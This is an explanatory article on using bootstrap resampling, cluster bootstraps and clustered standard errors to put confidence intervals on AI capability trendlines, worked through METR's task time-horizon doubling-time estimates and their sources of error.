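# Bootstrap and resampling methods for uncertainty in AI capability trendlines

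## How a capability trendline is fitted and what the bootstrap adds

A capability trendline is a line fitted to measurements of AI models' ability, plotted against the models' release dates. The vertical scale is usually logarithmic, so a straight line means steady exponential growth. Analysts tend to summarise the line by its doubling time, which is how long the measured ability takes to double. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this length had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

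After five years of growth, the task length would be about ten times as great at the fast end of that interval as at the slow end.

The interval comes from the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979). The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the original and repeating the analysis on each. It suits trendlines because they are fitted in two stages, and a textbook formula for the second stage does not account for errors in the first.

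### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's raw data are AI models' attempts at tasks, called runs. Its 2025 suite held 170 tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions that take a person a few seconds (which of these files is a shell script?) to programming and machine-learning projects that take many hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 21 tasks it had no such timings and relied on researchers' estimates. Each model made about eight runs at each task. METR now routinely does six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results. It counts every run as a pass or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

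The longer the task, the more often AI models fail it. The first stage of the fit describes that decline with a curve, one for each AI model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the AI model passes a given task, and *t* is the task's length in human time. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Large positive numbers map to values near 1, large negative numbers to values near 0, and zero to one half. The fit estimates *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR calls it the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

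Suppose an AI model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, with natural logarithms. The curve predicts that it will pass 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If β were 2, the predictions would be 94% and 6%. The curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so by this formula β is between about 0.8 and 1.

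To find *h* and β, the procedure searches for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Formally, it maximises

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where *S* is the share of runs at a task that the AI model passed and *w* is the task's weight. The weights exist because many tasks come in families, groups of similar tasks on which an AI model's results tend to rise and fall together. A task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*. Sixteen variations on one puzzle therefore carry the weight of four unrelated tasks.

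Kwa and colleagues adapted this specification from item response theory, a statistical framework for analyzing exam results. Exam boards usually estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, from the candidates' answers. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans, and estimates only the AI models' ability. Each model's curve is therefore fitted separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of earlier ones.

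Small choices in the fit can still change *h*. Until March 2026, METR's code included a penalty on large values of β, which METR now describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. When an AI model passes most of the suite, its 50% point lies among the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore overstated the horizons of the strongest AI models and tended to understate those of the weakest. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

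### From time horizons to a doubling time

After the first stage each AI model is a single point, with a release date *d* and a horizon *h*. The second stage puts a straight line through the points:

$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

Kwa and colleagues fit it by ordinary least squares, which picks the intercept *a* and slope *b* that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. In base 2, one step up the vertical axis is one doubling. If *d* is in days, *b* is therefore a number of doublings per day, and moving 1/*b* days to the right raises the line by exactly one step. So the doubling time is 1/*b*. (With natural logarithms it would be 0.693/*b*, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693.)

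A doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a slope of about 0.0048 doublings a day, or 1.76 a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 3.4 every year. The two ends of the series provide a rough check. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factof of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years, which is about one doubling every 190 days. The least-squares doubling time is somewhat longer because the fit also uses all the AI models in between.

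### Sampling error and coverage

The 207-day figure comes from 170 tasks and about a dozen AI models. Another team with the same brief would have written different tasks, and would have gotten different horizons and a different slope even with the same AI models. This variation from one sample to the next is called sampling error, and a confidence interval expresses it as a range.

The "95%" describes the procedure that produced the interval. If many teams repeated the whole study and computed intervals the same way, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually would is the procedure's coverage. Coverage can be lower than 95%, and a reader can't tell this from the interval alone.

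In some fields, researchers can check directly how often their intervals miss. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which studies how often AI search services cite particular websites, compared intervals from one sample with averages over nine daily samples. A few of the averages fell outside the intervals, and the paper notes that about one in twenty should. Intervals for a trendline can't be checked this way, because the industry's development of AI models from 2019 to 2025 can't be repeated.

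### The bootstrap, step by step

Efron's bootstrap uses the observed sample in place of the population to approximate how much an estimate would vary between samples, since more samples from the population aren't available. It gives each of the *n* observed points a probability of 1/*n* and draws new samples of the same size with replacement, so a point may appear three times in one sample and not at all in another. The spread of the estimate across these new samples approximates its spread across samples from the population. The approximation would be exact if the observed sample matched the population perfectly, and it gets worse as that sample gets smaller or less representative.

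For a trendline the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the resampling unit, meaning the thing to draw (a task, for instance, or an AI model), and count how many of them the real data contain. Call this number *n*.
2. Draw *n* units at random, with replacement. The result is one resample.
3. Run the entire analysis on the resample: refit the AI models' curves, refit the line through the new horizons, and record the slope.
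4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Call the number of repetitions *B*.
5. Sort the *B* slopes, cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, and report the values at the two cuts. This is the 95% percentile interval.

Step 3 gives the bootstrap its advantage over the ordinary regression formula. The formula treats each horizon as known, whereas the bootstrap lets the horizons vary between resamples, which carries their uncertainty into the slope. Step 1 requires the most judgement, because the interval reflects only the kinds of variation that the draw imitates. For the 207-day estimate, Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, drawn in nested stages from task families down to single runs.

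The mechanics are easiest to see on something smaller than a slope. Suppose an AI model tries eight tasks once each. It passes tasks A, B, D, F and G and fails C, E and H, for a pass rate of 62.5%. Three resamples of the eight tasks might look like this:

| Resample | Tasks drawn | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, C, D, F, G, H, H | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| 2 | B, C, C, E, E, F, G, H | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
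| 3 | A, B, B, D, D, E, F, G | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |

The first resample left out tasks B and E and by chance had the same pass rate as the original sample. The second included two of the failed tasks twice each, and the third included only one failure.

Three resamples show that the pass rate could easily have been different, but estimating the tails for a percentile interval takes many more. With 10,000 resamples, the frequencies become stable. About 28% of resamples contain five passes, 3.6% contain two or fewer, and 2.3% contain only passes. Cutting 2.5% off each end gives a pass-rate interval from 25% to 87.5%.

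Efron's simplest example used pass-or-fail data like these. The bootstrap is unnecessary there, because a standard formula gives the typical error of a pass rate *x* on *n* tasks as √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n*), about 17 percentage points here, and the bootstrap gives the same answer. But the same procedure also applies to the slope of a two-stage fit, which has no comparably simple formula. Using *B* resamples takes roughly *B* times the computing time of a single analysis. In 1979 Efron estimated that 1,000 resamples of a small classification problem would cost $4 on Stanford's mainframe.

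### What more resamples can and cannot buy

A bootstrap interval is meant to measure the random error that comes from the data. It also contains random error from using a finite number of resamples, so its endpoints move a little when the resampling is rerun with a different random seed.

The eight-task example shows the effects of both the number of resamples and the number of tasks. The interval's upper end is 87.5% because all eight draws are passes in 2.3% of resamples, just under the 2.5% cutoff. With only 1,000 resamples, that share exceeds the cutoff by chance about three times in ten, and the reported upper end jumps to 100%. This happens about one time in eight with 10,000 resamples and practically never with 100,000. More resamples would not narrow the interval, which still runs from 25% to 87.5% because there are only eight tasks. Eighty tasks with the same pass rate would narrow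 it to roughly 51% to 73%.

The number of resamples needed depends on the statistic and on how far into the tail the interval's endpoints lie. Textbooks commonly suggest about 1,000 for a percentile interval. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark on recovering research ideas from bibliographies, cites this rule but uses 2,000. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) used 10,000 for every test set, and its smaller test sets, one with only 45 questions, still gave wider intervals than its larger ones. Fewer than 1,000 can be enough. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, the intervals on the fitted coefficients did not change between 500 and 2,500 resamples.

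Intervals wider than 95% need more resamples because fewer draws fall beyond their endpoints. For some intervals in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026), only three to six of 1,000 resamples fell beyond the lower endpoint, and a later check used 20,000. In that paper's words, extra draws "do not create new market periods", and they do not create new eight-hour programming tasks either. For a trendline, a few thousand resamples and a second run with another seed will usually show whether the endpoints are stable. If they are, the remaining width comes from the data rather than from using too few resamples.

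A stable interval endpoint can still be inaccurate. Hesterberg (2014) writes in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples", meaning that it contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level implies. A dozen AI models, fitted with a trendline, are a small sample.

### Why intervals on doubling times are lopsided

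The line's natural parameter is its slope, but people quote the doubling time, and taking the reciprocal distorts the interval. Take a slope of two doublings a year, which is a doubling time of six months, and let the uncertainty around it grow evenly on both sides:

| Interval on the slope (doublings per year) | Interval on the doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 4.8 to 8 months |
| 1 to 3 | 4 to 12 months |
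| 0.5 to 3.5 | 3.4 to 24 months |
| 0 to 4 | 3 months to infinity |

As the lower end of the slope's interval approaches zero, the upper end of the doubling-time interval grows without limit, while its lower end hardly changes. A trendline with zero slope never doubles, so once the slope's interval reaches zero, the data give a lower limit on the doubling time but no upper limit. If the interval extends below zero, it also includes declining trends, which have no doubling time.

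Converting the endpoints this way is valid as long as all the slopes are positive. Efron pointed out that when a transformation only rises or only falls, each percentile of the bootstrap distribution maps onto a percentile of the transformed distribution. Taking a reciprocal swaps the lower and upper endpoints. The median can be converted the same way, but the mean can't, because a few nearly flat resamples, with doubling times of decades, can greatly increase the average doubling time.

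The rule breaks down when some resamples slope downwards. Their "doubling times" are negative, so sorting puts them below the doubling times of the fastest trends, even though they show no growth, and the percentiles become meaningless. It is safer to compute the interval for the slope and then convert it to doubling times, reporting only a lower bound on the doubling time if the slope interval includes zero.

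The slopes in METR's published intervals are far from zero, so taking the reciprocal to get doubling times distorts the intervals only mildly. In January, when it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for AI models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The interval extends further above the estimate (30 days) than below it (24 days), which is the direction of skew that the reciprocal would produce. But for the full series since 2019, on the older tasks, the estimate was 196 days with an interval of 162 to 223, which extends further below (34 days) than above (27 days). Converted back, that is a slope of 1.86 doublings a year with an interval of 1.64 to 2.25. The resampled slopes were skewed towards fast growth, which more than cancelled the reciprocal's stretching of the long end.

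The 2025 interval, 166 to 240 days, also extends further below the estimate (20%) than above it (16%), though Kwa and colleagues abbreviate it to "roughly ±19%".

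## Resampling task families, tasks and runs

A bootstrap of a time horizon can resample single runs, whole tasks or whole task families, and each choice simulates a different way of repeating the study. Resampling runs simulates giving the AI model new attempts at the same tasks, resampling tasks simulates writing new tasks for the same families, and resampling families simulates starting over with a new suite from the same source. The interval only describes uncertainty about the population that the simulated repeat draws from.

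An interval can hide a real difference if it includes variation that doesn't apply to the comparison. In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether this changed the results, METR estimated the horizons of five AI models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect. The lower figure is well inside the Vivaria interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, but that interval allows for a different set of tasks, and here only the runs were new. METR noted that its intervals overstate the variation between runs, and compared the scores task by task instead. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria.

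For a trendline, the usual question is whether another task suite would have given a similar slope, so both the tasks and the runs have to vary between resamples.

### METR's three stages

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Most of the tasks (157) come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. In one HCAST family, the tasks are to create crosswords of different sizes. Of the other tasks, 66 are single-step questions and five are day-long research projects. Each AI model attempts each task six to eight times, for roughly 1,400 to 1,800 runs in total.

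METR's bootstrap follows this nesting:

1. Draw families with replacement, as many as the suite contains. With 80 families, a typical resample leaves out about 37% of them and includes others two or three times.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family has.
3. Within each drawn task, draw runs with replacement, as many as the AI model made.
4. Recompute the weights, which are one over the square root of family size.
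5. Refit the logistic curve and record the horizon. For the trendline, refit the line as well.

Step 4 is needed because a family drawn twice has twice as many rows in the resample, so the original weights no longer fit. METR's code once omitted this step. The issue reporting the omission, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs," was one of the real issues from METR's own code repository that Kwa and colleagues used to test AI models. A METR maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes. A contractor took 113 minutes and got a quarter of the marks, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored zero on every attempt. METR's March 2026 description of the method includes the reweighting.

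Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimated in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 post for METR, that METR's whole analysis uses around 300,000 logistic fits. Most of them are used to compute the intervals.

The resulting intervals on individual horizons are wide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60 minutes on the current suite, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

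### A worked example

The following example shows how much the resampling unit matters, using a simple pass rate instead of the horizon. Suppose an AI model runs eight times on each of 14 tasks from three families.

| Family | Tasks | Passes out of 8, task by task | Pass rate | Weight per task | Weight of family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 75% | 1/2 | 2 |
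| C | 9 | 8, 8, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 1/3 | 3 |

With METR's weights, the overall pass rate is (1 × 100% + 2 × 75% + 3 × 33%)/6, or 58%. The 95% percentile interval around it depends on what the bootstrap redraws:

| Redrawn | Held fixed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Families and tasks | 53% to 63% |
| Tasks, with all their runs | Families | 43% to 75% |
| Families, with all their tasks and runs | Nothing | 33% to 100% |
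| Families, then tasks, then runs | Nothing | about 30% to 100% |

Redrawing runs changes very little because ten of the 14 tasks have either eight passes or none, so redrawing their runs always gives the same result. Redrawing tasks triples the interval's width, even though family A can't vary because it has only one task. Redrawing families doubles the width again because the three families have very different pass rates.

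The 100% endpoint is an artefact of having only three families. One resample in 27 (3.7%, above the 2.5% cutoff) consists of family A drawn three times. With 80 families, a single family will practically never fill a resample.

The pass rate also depends on the population. Counting every task equally gives 50%, and counting every family equally gives 69%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that these weightings estimate different quantities. Equal task weights describe a task drawn at random from the suite, while equal family weights describe a task from a randomly drawn family. METR's square-root weighting is a compromise that doesn't correspond to either kind of draw. The choice matters less in METR's data than in this example. METR found that dropping the family weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

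### Why eight runs are not eight independent results

METR's logistic curve assigns the same probability of success to all tasks of a given length. If runs were independent and each succeeded with that probability, an AI model would pass all eight or fail all eight runs of a task at its 50% horizon less than 1% of the time. Unanimous results would be common only on tasks that are very easy or very hard for it.

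Nguyen and Fithian counted the unanimous sets of runs in METR's data, which cover 26 AI models. A fit that treats runs as independent predicts that about 60% of the sets are unanimous. The actual share is 83%.

This is because tasks of the same length differ in ways the curve doesn't account for. METR cites GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It passes about a third of them every time, fails about a third every time, and has mixed results on the rest. Its success rate in that range is close to 50%, as the curve predicts, but a second run at a task usually gives the same result as the first.

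A rough calculation shows how little the extra runs add. Suppose GPT-5's mixed tasks are coin tosses. The correlation between two runs at the same task is then about two thirds. For *r* runs with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent runs, each at a different task, is

$$\frac{r}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

When ρ is two thirds, eight runs are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Six runs are also equivalent to about 1.4, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.5. Cutting from eight runs to six therefore loses almost no precision, and the effort saved would be far more useful for adding new tasks.

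Nguyen and Fithian include this dependence in their model. They give each pair of an AI model and a task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (which is flexible and covers the range from 0 to 1). A single parameter sets how correlated a pair's runs are, so a pair with many runs counts for less than the same number of independent runs would. METR tried something similar among its alternative fits for Claude Opus 4.6, but it set the correlation at only 0.1, much weaker than the GPT-5 example implies.

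METR's horizons can still be accurate because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, a fit that wrongly assumes independence can still estimate the success curve well. But an interval based on the same assumption would be unreliable. METR's bootstrap mostly avoids this problem because it draws whole tasks before it draws runs, so when the AI model always fails a task, those failures are included or left out together.

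### Counting the same noise more than once

Drawing with replacement at every stage is known to count some of the random variation more than once. A family's average result depends on which tasks its writers happened to produce, so drawing families already captures that variation. Drawing tasks within each family then adds it a second time, and variation between runs enters at all three stages.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a plain average over a balanced suite. Let the suite have *F* families, *m* tasks in each family and *r* runs at each task. Let σ²_F, σ²_T and σ²_R be the variances between families, between tasks within a family, and between runs at a task. If many teams each built such a suite, the variance of their averages would be

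$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{Fm}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{Fmr}$$

The three-stage bootstrap reproduces this sum on average, except that it multiplies each term by a factor of its own:

| Source of variation | Factor | With 80 families, 3 tasks each, 8 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1 − 1/*F* | 0.99 |
| Tasks | (1 − 1/*F*) + (1 − 1/*m*) | 1.65 |
| Runs | (1 − 1/*F*) + (1 − 1/*m*) + (1 − 1/*r*) | 2.53 |

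The numbers in the last column are close to METR's averages, though its actual task families vary widely in size. If all the variation came from runs, the interval would be about 59% too wide (the square root of 2.53 is 1.59). If it all came from tasks, the interval would be 28% too wide, and if it all came from families, the width would be about right.

METR's data are far from the worst case because runs at the same task often agree. In the GPT-5 example, random variation between runs accounts for only about 6% of the variance of a task's average over eight runs, so counting it two or three times has little effect. Double counting the variation between tasks could matter more. Its effect depends on how much tasks within a family differ, and it disappears for families with only one task, because the second stage can only redraw that same task.

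The simplest remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples only the top level and keeps everything below each unit drawn. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), this is common practice for nested data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the hierarchical bootstrap for texts nested within the people who wrote them. The cluster bootstrap draws people and keeps all their texts, while the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples each person's texts. The paper describes the hierarchical version as more conservative, meaning that its intervals tend to be wider. It cites *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (Saravanan et al., 2020), which reports simulations of firing neurons run partly because earlier work had raised this concern. In the three-family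 example, the cluster bootstrap gave an interval of 33% to 100% and resampling all three levels gave about 30% to 100%, so the lower levels made little difference.

Ignoring the nesting altogether makes the interval too narrow, which is a worse mistake than making it up to 28% too wide. If an analyst pools all of an AI model's runs and redraws them one by one, each task's eight runs are no longer kept together, and the resamples lose most of the variation between tasks. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) gives a formula for how much this kind of redraw misses when data form a table of rows and columns. With one row per task and eight runs in each row, the pooled redraw captures only about one eighth of the variance that comes from tasks.

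### Clustered standard errors

A formula can deal with the same dependence without any resampling. The ordinary standard error of an average squares each result's deviation from the mean and adds up the squares. The clustered standard error first adds the deviations within each cluster (a task or a family, for example) and squares the totals:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

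Here *N* is the number of results, *s_i* is a single result and *c* runs over the clusters. If results within a cluster are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the standard error is about the same as the ordinary formula gives. If they rise and fall together, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought clustered standard errors, long used by economists, to AI evaluation. It reports that properly clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, implements Miller's formulas, on the view that evaluators had the statistics but lacked a ready-made tool. It handles repeated attempts at the same item and comparisons of several AI models on the same questions.

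The worked example shows a gap of that size. Treating its 112 runs as independent gives the 58% pass rate a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while clustering by family gives about 15. For equal clusters of *n* results with correlation ρ, the clustered standard error is √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) times the independent one, which is at most √*n* times. Clusters of eight perfectly correlated runs would therefore inflate the standard error by a factor of 2.8. A factor above three requires more than nine results per cluster, and a family of several tasks easily has that many.

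For an average score on one benchmark, the clustered formula and the cluster bootstrap give similar answers when there are many clusters, and the formula is much faster to compute. Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's 79 families as the independent units when they test whether their own specifications predict results better than METR's. The slope of a trendline has no formula as simple as the clustered one, and the errors in the AI models' horizons are correlated because the models attempted the same tasks. The bootstrap includes this correlation in the slope's uncertainty, provided that each resample uses the same draw of tasks for all the models.

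### Are the tasks a random draw?

Both methods assume that the families in the suite are a random sample from some larger population. Nguyen and Fithian make this assumption explicit in their definition of the time horizon. They posit a distribution of tasks, *D*, and define an AI model's success curve as its average success on tasks drawn from *D* at each length. The horizon is derived from this curve, so it is also relative to *D*. Without knowing what *D* is, we can't say what true value the interval is supposed to cover.

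Kwa and colleagues describe how people wrote METR's tasks, checked them and discarded some, rather than drawing them from a list. For the shortest tasks, the writers produced 71 questions without looking at how AI models did on them, then dropped those that more than one human tester had failed, which left 66. The longer tasks had to be automatically scorable, and at least one person had to have completed each. These requirements rule out a lot of real software work, such as anything that depends on negotiating with colleagues.

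In a January post for METR, Kwa calls the distribution behind the suite "not super well-defined" and says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that AI models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If task writers favour tasks that current models fail, the suite's tasks may be harder for AI models than typical work of the same length, which would make the measured horizons too short. The bootstrap can't detect this bias, because every resample consists of tasks that went through the same selection.

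METR's enlargement of its task suite in January 2026 partially tests the random-draw assumption. METR kept 155 of the old 170 tasks (revising some of them), removed 15 and added 73. For AI models released since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. The new suite gives 131 days, just inside the lower end of that interval. Of the seven AI models in METR's table with horizons on both suites, six have new horizons within their old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below its old lower limit of 4.0.

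That result supports the intervals less than it may seem to, because METR says they describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and two thirds of these tasks were old. For a simple average, that much overlap would cut the expected gap between two suites roughly in half. The doubling time moved almost to the edge of the interval, which is therefore a larger change than one would expect from random redrawing. METR had also switched software and re-estimated fewer AI models. Still, its own explanation is that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to having no "rigid selection criteria" for adding tasks.

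At the least, the interval still measures how much the result depends on which of METR's tasks happen to be in the suite. Kwa explains the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 this way. The model's horizon on the old suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes. The code would produce a value below that limit in 2.5% of resamples, when the draw happens to favour harder tasks. A result that varies this much between resamples is fragile, whatever population the tasks represent.

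A reader can also treat the interval as a forecast of what METR would find if it built another suite with the same people, habits and filters. This is reasonable as long as those habits stay the same, but the January revision suggests that they drift. The interval doesn't cover other kinds of work. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. An interval computed by resampling software tasks, spanning a factor of two in each direction, doesn't reflect a gap that large.

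## Why the slope can be better known than any single point

All the AI models METR tests attempt the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every horizon comes out too long, and the line through them sits too high but is no steeper. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any particular AI model.

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the success rates of two AI models, compared task by task, have an average correlation of about 0.7. Part of this reflects task length, since nearly every AI model does better on ten-second tasks than on ten-hour ones. To remove the effect of length, they took each AI model's success rate on a task, subtracted the rate that its fitted curve predicts, and divided by the prediction. The correlation between these residuals is 0.38, so some tasks are harder for AI models in general than their length suggests, and a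 suite with many such tasks shortens every measured horizon. But the correlation is well below 1, so some errors may affect one AI model and not another.

### Which errors move the slope

Measure errors in doublings, so that an error of one doubling means a horizon that is wrong by a factor of two. The error in the horizon of AI model *i*, released on date *d_i*, can be split into three parts:

$$e_i = s + g\,(d_i-\bar d) + u_i$$

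Here *s* is the same for every AI model, and *u_i* is independent from one AI model to the next. The middle part changes steadily with release date, at a rate of *g* doublings a year, and is zero at the average release date, written *d* with a bar. Putting these errors through the least-squares formula gives the error in the slope:

$$\hat b - b = g + \frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)\,u_i}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

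The shared error *s* drops out of the slope because the formula multiplies it by the sum of the deviations from the average date, which is always zero. The independent errors partly cancel, and their effect shrinks with more AI models or a longer span of dates. The date-dependent error *g* goes into the slope in full, however many AI models there are.

Shared error drops out of the slope, which helps forecasts a great deal. In one example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a horizon of one working month (167 hours) eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If every horizon is really half as long as measured, that date is 0.6 years later. If the doubling time is really twice as long, the date is 4.8 years later.

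### Twelve AI models over six years

Suppose, for illustration, that twelve AI models come out at even intervals over six years, and the 95% interval on each model's horizon is a factor of two in either direction, or ±1 doubling. The squared deviations from the average release date, in years, add up to 42.5, and the square root of that is 6.5. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the slope is ±1/6.5, or ±0.15 doublings a year, which is about ±9% of METR's slope of 1.76 doublings a year. If every horizon is instead off by the same factor, the slope is unaffected.

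METR's published interval is about ±19%, twice as wide as it would be if the errors were independent. An error that varies with release date could explain the difference. Short tasks determine the horizons of early AI models, and long tasks determine the horizons of recent ones, so models released close together should have similar errors, but models released years apart may not.

To see the effect, let the six earlier AI models share one error and the six later ones share another, unrelated to it. When the later group is one doubling too high relative to the earlier group, the slope is too steep by 0.23 doublings a year. The gap between two unrelated errors of ±1 doubling is ±1.41 doublings, which makes the slope uncertain by ±0.33 doublings a year, or 18.5%. Other groupings give other answers:

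| How the twelve AI models share errors | 95% uncertainty in the slope |
|---|---|
| No sharing, twelve independent errors | ±8.7% |
| Neighbours in pairs, six errors | ±12.2% |
| Neighbours in fours, three errors | ±16.4% |
| Earlier six and later six, two errors | ±18.5% |
| All twelve together, one error | 0 |

Each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in all five rows, but the error on the slope differs between rows, so the points' error bars alone don't determine it. The slope error grows steadily as errors are shared among more neighbouring AI models, but it vanishes when all the models share the same error.

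The fourth row comes so close to METR's ±19% partly by luck. METR's AI models are not evenly spaced (only three of the twelve predate 2023), and its real errors don't fall into two neat groups.

### Where date-dependent errors come from

METR's suite comes close to having two halves, one that determines the early end of the trendline and one that determines the recent end. GPT-2 passed 40% of the 66 single-step questions, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. On the longer tasks, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored 1% or less, and Kwa and colleagues assigned GPT-2 zero without running it. The early end therefore depends almost entirely on those 66 questions, which come from only five families. AI models from GPT-4 onwards passed at least 97% of them, so the longer tasks mostly determine the later horizons. A resample that happens to draw the easier question families more often raises the early end of the line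 and leaves the recent end almost unchanged.

In his January post for METR, Kwa plays down the problem, arguing that the slope would be "pretty similar" whether GPT-2's horizon were half a second or three seconds. In the twelve-AI-model example, moving the oldest horizon by the same factor of six changes the slope by about 10%. METR's slope would change more, because METR has fewer early AI models to constrain the line. The changed slope would still be within the published interval, about halfway from the original estimate to the edge.

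Errors in the human times can also vary with date, though some errors don't affect the slope. Kwa notes that METR would get task lengths about 25% longer if it used the arithmetic rather than the geometric mean of human times. If that increase applied equally to short and long tasks, every horizon would grow by about 25% and the doubling time would stay the same.

In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from open-source projects, the timing error depends on task length. Annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. For the shortest category (under 15 minutes), Kwa and colleagues converted these estimates to a typical time of 3.9 minutes. When they had contractors do four of these tasks, the times were 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. For the one-to-four-hour category, the estimate of two hours was about right,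 though they timed only two people.

Underestimating the easy tasks shortens the horizons of weak AI models in particular:

| AI model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and almost six times on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days from their own tasks for 2024 AI models. They think the annotators' estimates may explain the gap, which is plausible but not demonstrated because there are so few timed tasks.

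Kwa argues that METR's long-run trend is much less vulnerable to errors in task length than the SWE-bench Verified trend, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and got the shortest right, the slope would be about 8% too steep. SWE-bench Verified's task lengths span only about seven doublings, and the error at the short end is about three doublings.

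The defence is weaker for short stretches of the trend. Kwa relays a caveat from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings. METR reports that people have timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its current suite. A consistent error in the times assigned to the other 26 would change the slope of a six-year trend only slightly, but it could distort an estimate of the rate of progress in 2025.

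### Joint and separate resampling

Joint resampling applies each draw of families and tasks to all the AI models, which preserves the correlations between their errors. For example, a draw that omits the crossword family omits it for both GPT-4 and o3. Only the runs within a task need a separate draw for each model, because the chance variation in one model's runs is independent of the variation in another's.

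Separate resampling draws a new set of tasks for each AI model. The interval on each individual horizon is the same as before, but the resampled errors are independent across AI models, even if the real errors are not. In the twelve-AI-model example, separate resampling would give about ±9% in all five rows of the table. That interval is too wide if all the AI models share one error, and about half as wide as it should be if the earlier half shares one error and the later half shares another. An analyst therefore can't assume that separate resampling is the cautious option.

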